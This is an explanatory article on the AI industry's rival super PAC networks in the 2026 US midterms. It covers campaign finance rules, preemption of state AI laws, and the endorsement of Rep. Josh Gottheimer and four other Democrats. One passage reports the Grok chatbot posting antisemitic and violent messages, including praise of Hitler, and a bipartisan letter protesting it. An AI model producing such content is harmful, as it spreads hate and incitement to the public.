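# Leading the Future's endorsement of Rep. Josh Gottheimer and the AI industry's money in the 2026 US midterms

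## The two AI political networks and the rules they work under

Leading the Future is a US super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Technology investors and executives launched it in August 2025 to elect politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A rival network, Public First, formed later that year to support candidates who favour regulating AI, and was partly funded by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Both networks spent heavily ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

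Both networks took an interest in Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. In February 2026, Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, ran advertisements in his district urging him to protect state AI laws. In April, news came out that Leading the Future had endorsed him. Neither the advertisements nor the endorsement put money into his campaign.

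### Who may give, and how much

A candidate for Congress usually has to win a party's nomination in a primary and then beat the other nominees in the November general election. Many districts lean so far towards one party that its primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so the same advertising budget can reach a larger share of the electorate.

The law counts the primary and the general as separate elections. For 2025–26, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 for each, or $7,000 in all, as the law firm Covington (2025) explained. Most ordinary political action committees (PACs), which collect limited donations and pass them on to candidates, may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to Akin's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025). Corporations may not give to federal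 candidates.

Two court rulings in 2010 freed super PACs from these limits. In January the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own funds on advertisements for or against candidates. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects and publishes campaign finance reports.) Two months later a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not cap donations to a committee that only spends independently of candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to these decisions and notes that Congress had not amended the main campaign finance statute to formally recognise them. The courts accept limits on political money only to prevent corruption, meaning the exchange of money for official acts. The argument is that no such exchange occurs if a donor's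 money never reaches the candidate and nobody arranges its use with the candidate. Critics reply that politicians can be just as grateful for advertisements as for direct donations.

Both AI networks also include a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. According to the IRS, such a group's main activity can be lobbying but cannot be campaigning for or against candidates.

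| | Candidate's campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Individuals, ordinary PACs, party committees | Individuals, companies, unions, other committees; not foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks | Individuals, companies, other groups |
| Limit on a gift | $3,500 per election from an individual | None | None |
| Public list of donors | Yes, above a small threshold | Yes, above a small threshold | Generally no |
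| Gifts to federal candidates | Small sums to other candidates | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Advertisements for or against candidates | Its own | Unlimited, without coordination | Allowed, but not as its main activity |

Campaign finance filings do not necessarily reveal the original source of a contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service. For example, when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) and many journalists use the term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where their money came from. The IRS does not hold a fuller list either, because 501(c) groups such as these no longer have to put donors' names and addresses on their tax documents, according to Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of US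 politics.

### Endorsements, contributions and independent expenditures

An endorsement is a public statement of support. It costs nothing and, on its own, does not appear in the FEC's records. A contribution is money or something else of value given to a campaign, which decides how to use it. An independent expenditure is money spent on a message that openly supports or opposes a candidate, without the candidate's involvement.

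A super PAC can endorse candidates and make unlimited independent expenditures, such as advertising, but it cannot contribute to a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future therefore could not give money to Gottheimer's campaign, though its donors could each give up to $3,500 per election as individuals. The campaign's reports would list those contributions under the donors' names. Measuring the money that came with an endorsement requires both the super PAC's reports, for advertising, and the campaign's reports, for donors' contributions.

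To count as an independent expenditure an advertisement must contain "express advocacy", which the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines as a message that unmistakably urges a candidate's election or defeat. Phrases such as "Smith for Congress" qualify automatically. Without them, the advertisement still qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever its author intended. An advertisement that asks viewers to ring their representative about a bill normally falls short of this. It is an issue advertisement, and a 501(c)(4) can run it without using up its limited room for campaign work. The difference matters to anyone trying to follow the money, because groups must disclose independent expenditures in regular reports and in special reports within 24 or 48 hours, while an issue advertisement may never reach the FEC at all. (Broadcast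 advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election are an exception.)

The ban on coordination is narrower than the word suggests. For an advertisement to count as coordinated, it must meet all three parts of an FEC test:

- Someone other than the candidate pays for it.
- Its content falls into one of several categories. Express advocacy is one, and so is the reuse of campaign material. Another is any mention of a House or Senate candidate, if the advertisement runs in that candidate's district or state within 90 days of the election.
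- The two sides have had a particular kind of contact. The campaign may have asked for the advertisement, or helped to decide its content, audience or timing, or told the payer about its plans and needs. Information that passes through a shared consultant or a recent former employee can also count.

Much contact remains legal. A candidate may answer a group's questions about policy, as long as they don't discuss campaign plans. The group may also use anything the candidate has published, including speeches, press releases and the campaign's website. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* describes a questionnaire in which Public First Action asked candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general about transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers and the division of labour between states and Washington. A candidate can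 therefore learn which positions a well-funded group favours, and express them, without breaking any rule.

On 30 June 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Supreme Court ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* that limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates are unconstitutional (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling did not give super PACs the same freedom. *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, predicted that donors would find parties more attractive than before but that super PACs and 501(c)(4)s would stay popular.

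### Preemption

Preemption is the principle that, under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can choose how far preemption goes. A federal law may set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, or it may bar states from regulating the matter at all, even without creating a federal rule to replace theirs.

AI companies care about federal preemption because states have legislated where Congress has not. New York passed the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and California has a similar law. Supporters of preemption say that a developer who sells the same model everywhere should not face different rules in each state. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of whatever his party does on AI (*What AI companies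 want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state rules and put little or nothing in their place. In the same article, Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democratic AI commission with Gottheimer and Rep. Valerie Foushee, spoke of "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing."

In 2025 the AI industry in effect sought to preempt state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. Companies that wanted light regulation tried twice to get Congress to approve a moratorium on state regulation of AI, and failed both times, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In December President Donald Trump issued an executive order that targeted state AI laws and called for a national framework. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute, so the industry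 still needed votes in Congress for lasting preemption. That partly explains why it put so much money into congressional races the following year. Stan (2026) argues more broadly in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that companies are fighting over who gets to write the rules.

The two networks are closer on federal preemption of state AI laws than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws as such, pointing to its support for the RAISE Act. That support came late, after Governor Kathy Hochul had gotten legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, bringing it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then spent millions against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the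 stronger version, when he ran for Congress. Public First Action has fought attempts to preempt state laws, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, then "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

By their own accounts, both networks could accept a single national law. They differ over what it must contain before it overrides state laws, and each could call its own, quite different bill "comprehensive". The division between them is not clear-cut. One of Public First Action's first advertisements, in Tennessee, praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which Axios describes as an attempt to write into law the national framework in Trump's order.

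### Leading the Future

Two political consultants, one from each party, run the group. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for Republicans, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (Fortune, 2025).

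The launch release, carried in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), presents the group as the work of "leading AI companies and innovators" with more than $100 million already committed. The backers it names are mostly investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway of SV Angel and Joe Lonsdale of 8VC, who also co-founded the data company Palantir. It also lists Greg and Anna Brockman and one AI company, the search firm Perplexity. OpenAI is not on the list. Greg Brockman is its president, but his gifts are personal, a distinction blurred by the occasional label "OpenAI's super PAC".

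The release also said that the group's super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, supporting candidates who share its agenda and opposing those who do not. The nonprofit side would develop policy, score legislators on their votes and respond to what the group called "misinformation and anti-innovation narratives". The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand nationwide in 2026.

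Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes some of it to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filings behind Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot that runs issue advertisements. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the nonprofit would promote federal rather than state regulation.

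Keeping separate committees for the two parties has a practical benefit. Every independent expenditure must carry a notice naming the group that paid for it, so a Democratic primary voter who reads the notice sees "Think Big", which backs Democrats, and no mention of the sister committee that backs Republicans. The Public First network is set up the same way and gets the same benefit.

The group describes its aims in terms of jobs, China and uniform rules. It told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the candidates it supports will work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" that also protects children, users and communities. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Moffatt and Vlasto complained at the launch of a "patchwork of regulation" and called their organisation "the counterforce". The spokesman Jesse Hunt went further in a statement to NOTUS, accusing unnamed groups of wanting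 "to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". The group does not say in these statements which obligations on AI developers it would accept in a federal law. Its support for the softened RAISE Act is better evidence of that.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress founded the rival network in late 2025: Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. According to an account published by the Institute for Family Studies, they presented it from the start as an answer to the industry's $100 million. The network is centered on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and includes three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which works with both parties. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's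 *Public First*, a page from a project that tracks technology companies' political spending.

Its best-known backer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. A spokesman told CNBC that the money can be used only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. If so, it can pay for issue advertisements but not for independent expenditures. The restriction covers only that gift, and because the gift pays for public education, the group may have more of its other donations left to spend on elections.

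Public First Action's other donors are harder to identify. The group does not publish a list, and Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given, but outsiders have no filing to check this against. Build American AI can also legally keep its donors private, but Leading the Future raises most of its money through a super PAC, which must name its donors, while the Public First network is centred on a nonprofit. The public record therefore shows more about who funds the industry's side than about who funds its opponents.

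Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the group as an advocate of AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. Stewart spoke there of protecting children and defending American workers, which is similar to the other network's language. CNBC found that both networks accept some guardrails and overlap on keeping children safe online. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect the policies Anthropic promotes would serve Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, since Anthropic, like Leading the Future's donors, has a commercial stake in how the government regulates AI, but it does not settle whether either side's policies are good.

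### The model both networks follow

The crypto industry wanted friendlier laws, so it spent heavily on the 2024 elections through super PACs such as Fairshake. CNBC puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million, while NOTUS reports that the industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million in the general elections alone. The money supported friendly candidates in both parties, including the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won Senate seats and later voted for major crypto legislation. It also helped defeat a few opponents, most prominently Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. A major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, then became law.

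It is unclear how much of this Fairshake caused. Brown was a Democrat defending his seat in a state that Trump carried on the same day, and he might have lost anyway. But the model works as long as other politicians believe the money mattered. A member of Congress who has no strong view on crypto, and who has seen a colleague lose after tens of millions in hostile advertising, has good reason to avoid provoking the industry. The industry then gains influence without spending money on that member's race. This is why the size of the fund matters even before it is spent, and why such groups are glad to announce what they have raised.

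Leading the Future took both its method and Vlasto from the crypto industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) makes the comparison in its title. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, applies it to donors on both sides and counts Anthropic among those "closely tracking" the crypto industry's approach. Public First also has a large fund and committees for each party, and it has both supported and opposed candidates. But Carson describes its purpose mostly as protection. He told NOTUS that he wants candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they so much as raise AI policy. Legislators who expect Public First to defend them have less reason to fear Leading the Future.

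Although his side had pledged half as much money as its rival at the time, Carson told NOTUS that it had "85% of the public sentiment". The nearest figure in the same article is from a Gallup poll, in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. But people can hold that opinion without voting on it, and in July 2026 Axios judged that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

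Because both networks support politicians in both parties, they sometimes back the same person. Leading the Future put $5 million behind Rep. Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Donalds was also one of four Republicans featured in a $15 million Public First Action project for lawmakers who have backed AI guardrails, as the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported.

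## Public First Action's advertisements about Gottheimer, February 2026

Like Donalds, Gottheimer drew the attention of both networks, and Public First Action got to him first.

### Gottheimer's record on AI

Gottheimer has represented New Jersey's 5th congressional district, in the north of the state, since 2017. He is one of the more moderate House Democrats and often sponsors bills with Republicans. In 2025 he ran for governor and lost the Democratic primary. He used AI to make one of his advertisements in that race, and his campaign spent more on it than any campaign had previously spent on an AI-based advertisement, according to the New Jersey Globe's *New Jersey's new and controversial frontier in campaign advertising*.

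Gottheimer holds two posts that bear on AI. He is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee's subcommittee for the National Security Agency and cybersecurity. In December 2025 he became a founding co-chair of the House Democratic AI commission, which House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had just announced. The commission's job was to draft the party's AI agenda, teach other Democrats about the technology and hold briefings with companies, academics and civil society groups, according to his office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

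The commission has no formal power over bills. Only Democrats sit on it, and Republicans controlled Congress, as Fox (2025) pointed out in *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*. The co-chairs' opinions mattered anyway, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had fewer. A preemption bill that the co-chairs liked would have had a much better chance of winning Democratic votes than one they opposed.

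By late February 2026, Gottheimer had helped lead at least six bipartisan AI bills. Several concern China or national security. The first, from February 2025, would stop federal employees from using the Chinese AI app DeepSeek on government devices. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, compared the ban to the existing policy for TikTok. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act aims to protect American AI from foreign threats, and the GUARD Act would set up an AI institute at a military college.

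Other bills would help companies build or adopt AI. The Liquid Cooling for AI Act supports technology that makes data centres more efficient. On 18 February 2026, five days before the advertisements began, Gottheimer introduced the AI Workforce Training Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on teaching workers to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee per year, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026).

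Gottheimer's most sharply criticized bill is the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, which he helped introduce in July 2025 with French Hill, an Arkansas Republican. It would create "Innovation Labs" at financial regulators. Gottheimer's office presents these as places to test AI projects. Shaw and Moore (2025), in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, describe them as places where firms could try out AI products under looser rules and without the usual threat of enforcement. Both descriptions can be accurate, since such testing schemes work by relaxing the rules. Shaw and Moore also report that Gottheimer owns up to tens of millions of dollars in stock in technology giants that want to stop states from regulating AI. The shares give him a financial interest in the question, but they do not show how he would vote on it.

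Gottheimer had also directly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic and violent messages on X, including support for Adolf Hitler. Gottheimer, Tom Suozzi (a New York Democrat) and Don Bacon (a Nebraska Republican) led a letter to Musk about the posts. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok AI's Antisemitic and Violent Posts* (2025), from Gottheimer's office, describes the letter.

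An outsider can infer little about Gottheimer's view of preemption from his votes. In mid-2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Gottheimer and every other Democrat who took part voted against the House bill. It was the centrepiece of Trump's tax and spending agenda, and they would have opposed it even without the moratorium. That autumn negotiators considered a similar measure for the annual defence bill but dropped it after objections from both parties, according to Fox. When the advertisements began, Gottheimer had not yet faced a separate vote on preemption.

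### The campaign

Public First Action's advertisements started airing on Monday 23 February 2026, and Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times* reported on them that day. In *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz*, Currier (2026) quotes the main passages of her article. The campaign cost $300,000, focused on New Jersey and was likely to last several weeks. The group had several similar campaigns elsewhere in the country.

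The advertisement opens with AI-generated headlines and AI-generated pictures of women smiling on social media. It then urges voters to tell their representative to vote against a bill that would block states from creating protections against AI scams. It says of Gottheimer, "He can make sure A.I. serves us, not the other way around," and also says, "New Jersey families come before Big Tech's bottom line."

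Scams are an easy example for the group to use because almost everyone opposes them. The state laws at stake cover much more, including algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and what developers must disclose about their models. People can reasonably disagree about whether each state should write its own rules on those subjects. Whether a federal law would stop states from protecting people against scams depends on the exceptions Congress includes, which a short advertisement has no room to explain.

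The line about Big Tech also omits that Anthropic, itself a large AI company, had announced its gift to Public First Action eleven days earlier. Anthropic restricted that money to public education, and the campaign fits that restriction, but outsiders cannot tell whose money paid for it.

The timing makes more sense as preparation than as a response to an imminent vote, since the House draft on which Gottheimer eventually had to take a position came out only in June. By raising the question with his constituents in February, Public First Action could try to get a commitment from him before the details of a bill gave him reasons to compromise.

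### Whether the advertisements were "against" him

Public First Action's advertisements were fairly polite issue ads, and calling them "ads against Gottheimer" would be misleading. The lines Kang reported present him as someone with the power to protect New Jersey families and ask viewers to encourage him to use it. None of them criticises his record, mentions an opponent or asks voters to reject him.

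"Advertisements pressing Gottheimer" describes what viewers saw, though the harsher description has some merit. An advertisement that asks a politician to put families before Big Tech also suggests that he might not. It was an election year, and Gottheimer would have known that a network whose super PACs support and oppose candidates could later run less friendly advertisements. Pressure of this kind works partly because of what the sponsor might do next, but the possibility of a later attack does not make these advertisements an attack.

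Later in the year, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a separate group that Carson leads, used the same approach with another Democrat, lobbying her through her own voters while leaving room to work with her afterwards. It ran a campaign in Massachusetts urging Rep. Lori Trahan to oppose the preemption of state AI laws. ARI said it wanted to let her know that "we should not freeze state laws" and argued that she had many ways to pass federal safeguards without overriding state ones.

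### Why the FEC did not need a report

Public First Action had to report its issue advertisement to the FEC only if it counted as an "electioneering communication", a broadcast advertisement that refers to a candidate shortly before an election. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* lists all the conditions an advertisement must meet to count as one.

| Condition | The February advertisements |
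|---|---|
| Runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio | Met by anything that aired there; online advertisements do not count |
| Clearly identifies a federal candidate | Met: Gottheimer was running for re-election |
| Can reach at least 50,000 people in the district | Very likely met by any television advertisement in northern New Jersey |
| Sponsor spends more than $10,000 on such advertisements in the year | Met thirty times over, if the whole budget went on television and radio |
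| Runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election | Not met |

The advertisements probably ran too early to count as electioneering communications. New Jersey held its primary on 2 June, so the window for these ran from 3 May to 2 June, according to the FEC's *Electioneering communications periods*. The campaign started 69 days before the window opened, so it would have had to run for about ten weeks to fall inside it. Kang's report suggested a much shorter run.

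If Public First Action had shown the same advertisement on television in mid-May, it would have had to file a report within 24 hours. Renaud warns nonprofits in *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6* that these reports can require the names of certain contributors, which is a real drawback for a group that keeps its donors private. The group didn't necessarily choose February to avoid the rule, though. Advertisers who want to influence a vote in Congress have to follow Congress's timetable, and preemption was already a live issue that winter.

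Public First Action is a nonprofit, although Kang's article calls it "a super PAC operation", which is a fair label for the network as a whole. The distinction matters because a super PAC has to include its advertising spending in its regular FEC reports whatever the date. Anyone who looks only at the FEC's independent expenditure data could therefore miss the February campaign and conclude that the Public First network had spent nothing on Gottheimer.

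The FEC's *Coordinated communications periods* lists 4 March as the start of the coordination test's 90-day period in New Jersey, nine days after the advertisements started. Any that still ran after that date met the content part of the test, but nothing in Kang's account suggests that Gottheimer's campaign was involved in them. A campaign might have been happy with the line "He can make sure A.I. serves us", but most campaigns would not ask a group to get voters to call their own candidate's office.

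The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, also requires television and radio stations to keep public records of requests to buy time for issue advertisements on a "political matter of national importance". An advertisement qualifies if it mentions a candidate or a national legislative issue. The station must record every candidate and every such issue mentioned, along with the buyer's name, a contact person and a list of the buyer's executives or board members, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Political Advertising Public File Obligations* (2019). These files can show who bought the time and when the advertisement ran, but not who funded the buyer.

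### His statement on the White House framework

On 20 March, 25 days after the advertisements began, the White House released a framework for national AI policy. Gottheimer responded the same day in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026). He called the framework "a half-measure" and objected that it "broadly blocks state AI laws" while lacking key consumer protections and strong accountability for AI companies, but he credited it for steps on child safety and energy costs.

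"Preemption only makes sense if federal law effectively replaces what states have built," he said, and the replacement had to be a comprehensive standard that protects Americans. He did not consider voluntary standards enough. He also wanted action on jobs, science education, deepfakes and the safety of AI models and agents.

This was close to what Public First Action wanted. When Anthropic announced its gift in February, the group's priorities included opposing the preemption of state AI laws "without a strong federal standard", according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The group had asked Gottheimer's constituents to press him on preemption, and within a month he had criticised a preemption plan on nearly the same grounds. Public First Action could present this to donors as a result of its advertisements.

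The order of events, however, is weak evidence that the advertisements influenced the statement. A co-chair of the Democrats' AI commission would be expected to comment on a major White House AI policy the day it came out, so the framework's release is enough to explain the statement's date. Opposing the framework was also the easy choice for a Democrat after Trump's executive order in December and the objections to preemption from both parties.

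On 5 March the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of House members allied with unions, also pressed Gottheimer, writing to him and the commission's other co-chairs about the AI policy framework they were developing. The letter may have influenced his call for help with "workforce challenges", but he may also have made that call without outside pressure, because he had introduced his own bill on training workers before either the letter or the advertisements.

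Public First Action's choice of target is another reason to doubt that the advertisements caused Gottheimer's statement. A group with $300,000 to spend on persuasion has good reason to choose a legislator who already leans its way or is undecided over one who is certain to refuse. Gottheimer had spoken of the need for AI "guardrails" in December, when he joined the commission. If the group chose him because he seemed likely to agree, his agreement a month later would be expected even if the advertisements had no effect.

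The evidence would be much better if Gottheimer had firmly supported preemption before 23 February and then reversed his position, but his bills and votes from before that date do not show such support. The advertisements may still have had a smaller effect, such as making him more careful or prompting calls to his office. The statement mentions neither the advertisements nor Public First Action.

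Gottheimer did not take up everything Public First Action might have liked. He described AI as a "Cold War-era-style race with China" that America must win, and said he was working on "clear and consistent rules of the road" that would let the American AI industry lead. Both statements were consistent with Leading the Future's own messaging. Anthropic supported Public First Action, but Gottheimer still pressed the company. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that he wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 April to demand an explanation of recent source code leaks and of changes to the company's internal safety policies.

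## Leading the Future's endorsement of Gottheimer and four other Democrats, April 2026

News that Leading the Future had endorsed Gottheimer came out one week after he pressed Anthropic about its leaks and safety policies. On 9 April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) listed him among the group's "recent endorsements", along with fellow House Democrats Sam Liccardo of California and Yvette Clarke of New York. By 15 April, when CNBC covered the story, the list also included Jimmy Gomez of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

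The exact date of the endorsements is uncertain. Guardrails Alliance's *The endorsed · Class of 2026*, a web page that mocks the Democrats on Leading the Future's list, credits its endorsement data to The Hill, a Washington newspaper, which may have reported the news first. The date matters because on 20 March Gottheimer criticised the White House's AI framework, which Leading the Future's nonprofit arm supported. Leading the Future either chose him after he had rejected the plan or chose him earlier and let the endorsement stand.

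Leading the Future does not appear to have explained why it picked these five. In May it endorsed three more House Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Vlasto, its co-leader, then told Axios that the group wanted "a broad coalition of policymakers at the federal and state level" who would put "the politics and extremes aside". When a reporter asked why it was supporting Hoyle, the group declined to explain and sent the same statement, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*.

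The best account of how someone gets onto the list also comes from Hoyle's spokesman, who told Transformer that she had filled in a candidate questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. He said that she had not sought the endorsement and learned of it only when the group announced it. If the April endorsements worked the same way, Gottheimer's is evidence that the group approved of him, but it doesn't necessarily reflect his view of the group.

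### The other four

Shaw describes Gottheimer and Liccardo as "business-friendly moderates", which makes an industry group's interest in either of them unsurprising. Liccardo, a former mayor of San Jose, represents part of Silicon Valley. In 2025 he chaired the innovation and technology working group of the New Democrats, a centrist group in the House, according to the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2025). He also has his own political group, Innovation for Good, which supports "pragmatic, pro-innovation House Democrats in competitive districts". A good relationship with Liccardo could therefore help the industry with other Democrats, including some who have not yet won a seat.

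Subramanyam is another natural choice. He advised the Obama White House on technology policy, and his district in northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres.

Gomez, who represents part of Los Angeles, has served with Gottheimer on the House Intelligence Committee, according to a membership list from the committee's Democrats. He looks like a stranger choice because he refuses money from corporate PACs. In February, End Citizens United (2026), which campaigns against big money in politics, endorsed him and 18 other House members for that reason. Leading the Future's endorsement did not break his promise, which covers only contributions to his campaign. Such a promise is limited, since a candidate can turn down a $5,000 cheque from a company's PAC and still benefit from unlimited advertising that the company's executives pay for.

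Of the five, Clarke, who represents central Brooklyn, is the hardest to describe as a supporter of light regulation. Shaw notes that she has proposed new federal rules for "high-impact" AI systems in areas such as housing, employment and credit. Her bill would give companies that build or use such systems more duties than they have now. But it is a federal bill, and Leading the Future says it wants federal rules.

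Guardrails Alliance calls Clarke "a surprising endorsee" and suggests the endorsement was related to Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in another New York City district. It offers no evidence that she had any part in that campaign.

### The letter of 15 April

On 15 April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, and 13 other groups published a letter asking each of the five members to "disavow support" from Leading the Future and reject its endorsement. The signatories included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several groups that work on privacy, disability rights or children's safety online. They chose the day super PACs' first-quarter reports were due at the FEC, so reporters were already writing about the money.

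The letter's main argument is about the donors. The groups wrote that Leading the Future had taken more than $50 million from "Trump's allies atop OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz", and said these donors were profiting from unsafe AI, government contracts and surveillance for the immigration agency ICE.

The total is about right. Shaw reports $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, or $50 million from those four alone. The link to Trump is also real, since Greg Brockman has given millions to support him. The description of Palantir is less accurate, because the donor, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company but now runs the investment firm 8VC.

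The letter also calls such super PACs "Trump-connected", which fits Leading the Future's donors better than the people who run it. Vlasto, one of its two leaders, comes from Democratic politics, and the White House was irritated when the group launched. But its donors want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and so does Trump. For a Democrat deciding whether to accept its help, that shared aim may matter more than whether the White House likes the group.

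The groups also cited polls in which large majorities worry about AI's effects on young people, jobs and privacy. They concluded that voters want stronger guardrails and that "LTF's political mission is to ensure that never happens". In a second statement from the Tech Oversight Project that day, its executive director, Sacha Haworth, called preemption "universally hated". She said that voters favour, by two to one, letting states pass their own AI laws, but that ratio means about a third of voters with an opinion disagree.

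Leading the Future says that it opposes only state regulation and would accept some federal safeguards. But Transformer reported in May that the group had not endorsed any specific bill, which makes its claim hard to test.

The signatories' third argument was that if Congress overrode state laws, it would concentrate "regulatory authority in Trump's hands" and strip away protections for children, creators and consumers. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), the press release that came with the letter, cites as examples state laws against dangerous AI products for children and against companies using personal data to set individual prices.

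This argument probably had the best chance of persuading House Democrats, because it didn't depend on their view of AI. A Democrat who wanted national rules might still hesitate to let the Trump administration enforce them. But how much power would move to Washington depends on the bill. Congress could, for example, let state attorneys general enforce a federal standard, or leave state laws on children alone. Gottheimer had made part of this argument in March, when he complained that the White House wanted to block state laws without putting enough in their place.

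The signatories asked nothing of Democrats supported by the other network, Public First. One such Democrat was Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic AI commission with Gottheimer. Transformer reported that her primary opponent attacked her over Public First's support. The groups' main objection was to preemption, which Public First had campaigned against, so they had a consistent reason to treat the two networks differently. But they also objected to wealthy technology companies using elections to shape the rules for their own products, and Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action raises the same concern.

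### What a disavowal could have done

None of the five had money from the group to return, and they could not have stopped it from advertising for them. A disavowal would have been only a public statement, and the signatories presented it as a "powerful signal" of commitment to children, workers and immigrants.

The five do not seem to have sent that signal. Transformer wrote in mid-May that Hoyle "would have been the first" to distance herself publicly from an endorsement by the group, which means none of the five had done this in the month after the letter. Leading the Future does not appear to have answered the letter publicly either.

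Hoyle's attempt to respond suggests why staying silent was attractive. She had called an earlier White House attempt to override state AI laws "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal". When Transformer asked about the endorsement, she replied that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman said she did not seek support from groups that fail to "advance the common good".

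Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment. Shortly afterwards, Hoyle's office sent a new statement and revised it several times. In the last version, she said the group had endorsed her because it was building a broader coalition, and that ignoring the industry would mean putting "our heads in the sand".

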